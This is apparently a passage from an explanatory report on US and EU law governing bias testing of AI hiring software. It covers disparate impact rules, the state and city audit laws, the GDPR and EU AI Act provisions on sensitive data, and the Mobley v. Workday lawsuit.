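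The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or set different cutoffs by race or sex. In the 1980s, many state employment offices had reported applicants' scores on a federal aptitude test as percentiles within their own racial group. The ratings example's separate pass marks of 9 for men and 6 for women would also be illegal if a ranker's score counts as a test score, which seems likely. Pope and Sydnor's correction, which ignores each applicant's own sex, is probably safer legally.

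The same act wrote disparate impact into Title VII, and an employer can't tell whether it has a disparate impact without comparing groups. Avoiding disparate impact can conflict with the law's ban on treating people differently by race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. But the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. So a firm is probably safer searching for a less discriminatory model before it scores real applicants than after it has seen who would lose.

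Since 2025 the federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law, which gives employers a reason to measure how their screens affect different groups. In April that year, President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, and the EEOC decided to close its pending disparate impact complaints by the end of September. The order didn't change Title VII, so applicants can still bring these cases themselves. But an employer worried mainly about federal investigators now has more reason to leave race and sex out of its model and less reason to check the results for disparities.

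### State, city and European rules on hiring software

States and cities have moved the other way.

| Rule | What it requires | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, enforced since July 2023 | A yearly independent audit of selection rates by race and sex, with published results | Measurement |
| California, since October 2025 | No discrimination by automated systems, including through proxies; records kept for four years | Measurement, because bias testing counts as evidence in a lawsuit |
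| Illinois, since January 2026 | No AI with a discriminatory effect, and no use of ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected attribute | Both |
| Colorado, as passed in 2024 | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including impact assessments | Measurement |

Of the four rules, only New York City's requires employers to calculate the ratio. It doesn't require them to pass, and it covers only software that carries substantial weight in the decision. The city's guidance doesn't allow guessed race and sex data, which avoids the errors described above. But several employers can rely on one audit of a shared tool, so an audit can have the same pooling problem as the warehouse and call-center example.

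Illinois is unusual in naming a specific proxy, ZIP codes. In the earlier example, a ranker used applicants' addresses after the warehouse deleted their records. Removing the addresses as well would have restored callbacks to 56 Black applicants with clean records. The warehouse could delete ZIP codes without collecting data on race, but it would need that data to find out whether the remaining features still had a discriminatory effect.

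In 2025, Colorado's legislature postponed the effective date of its 2024 act to June 30, 2026. Employers there should check for later changes instead of relying on the original text.

Measuring the effect of race is harder in Europe. Wang and colleagues point out that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts the collection of data on racial or ethnic origin, so a firm may be unable to check whether its own model is fair. Checking for a gap between men and women is easier because sex isn't on the GDPR's list of specially protected data.

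The EU's AI Act, which classes recruitment software as high-risk, makes an exception. Its 2024 text lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias if nothing else, including artificial data, would work. They must limit access to the data and delete it afterward. The European Commission designed the 2026 amendment partly to extend this permission to firms that use AI systems and to providers of other kinds of AI. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that the amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to two new dates. The earlier date, December 2, 2027, applies to recruitment software. Ceccon and colleagues write that the Act doesn't explain how a provider should check for bias, so firms can't be sure when they have done enough.

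### The Workday lawsuit

The biggest American test of these rules is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley claims that Workday, which sells hiring software, discriminates against applicants through its AI screening tools. In May 2025 the court let people aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The court found that he had sufficiently alleged a single policy of using Workday's recommendation system to score or screen applicants. This was a preliminary step with a low standard of proof.

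The case has since grown. By April 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether an appeals court should immediately decide if the age discrimination law allows a disparate impact claim here, according to Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026). In June the judge refused to dismiss claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. Gao and colleagues describe the claims as covering Black applicants and women as well as older workers.

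Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings Workday made on November 10. In one, Workday opposes the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of nationwide groups that could include millions of applicants. In the other, it asks the judge to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Workday argues that its customers, not Workday, reject applicants, and that there is no evidence that its software scored most of those people. It also says that plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. Most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so this comparison is weak evidence of whether the software discriminates. A useful comparison would look at callback rates for older and younger applicants at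 the two kinds of employer.

The plaintiffs may not be able to make that comparison. According to Workday, their expert didn't analyze age because the data they obtained from the company doesn't include it. When a vendor doesn't record an attribute, neither side can easily show whether its software treats the groups alike. Under the usual disparate impact test, the plaintiffs have to produce evidence first, so missing data can help the vendor.

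Workday also argues that a court would have to judge the software's role job by job. The pymetrics study supports looking at each position separately, though a court could do that for many positions in a single case. On March 9, 2027, Judge Rita Lin is due to hear the plaintiffs' request and Workday's motion to break up the age group.
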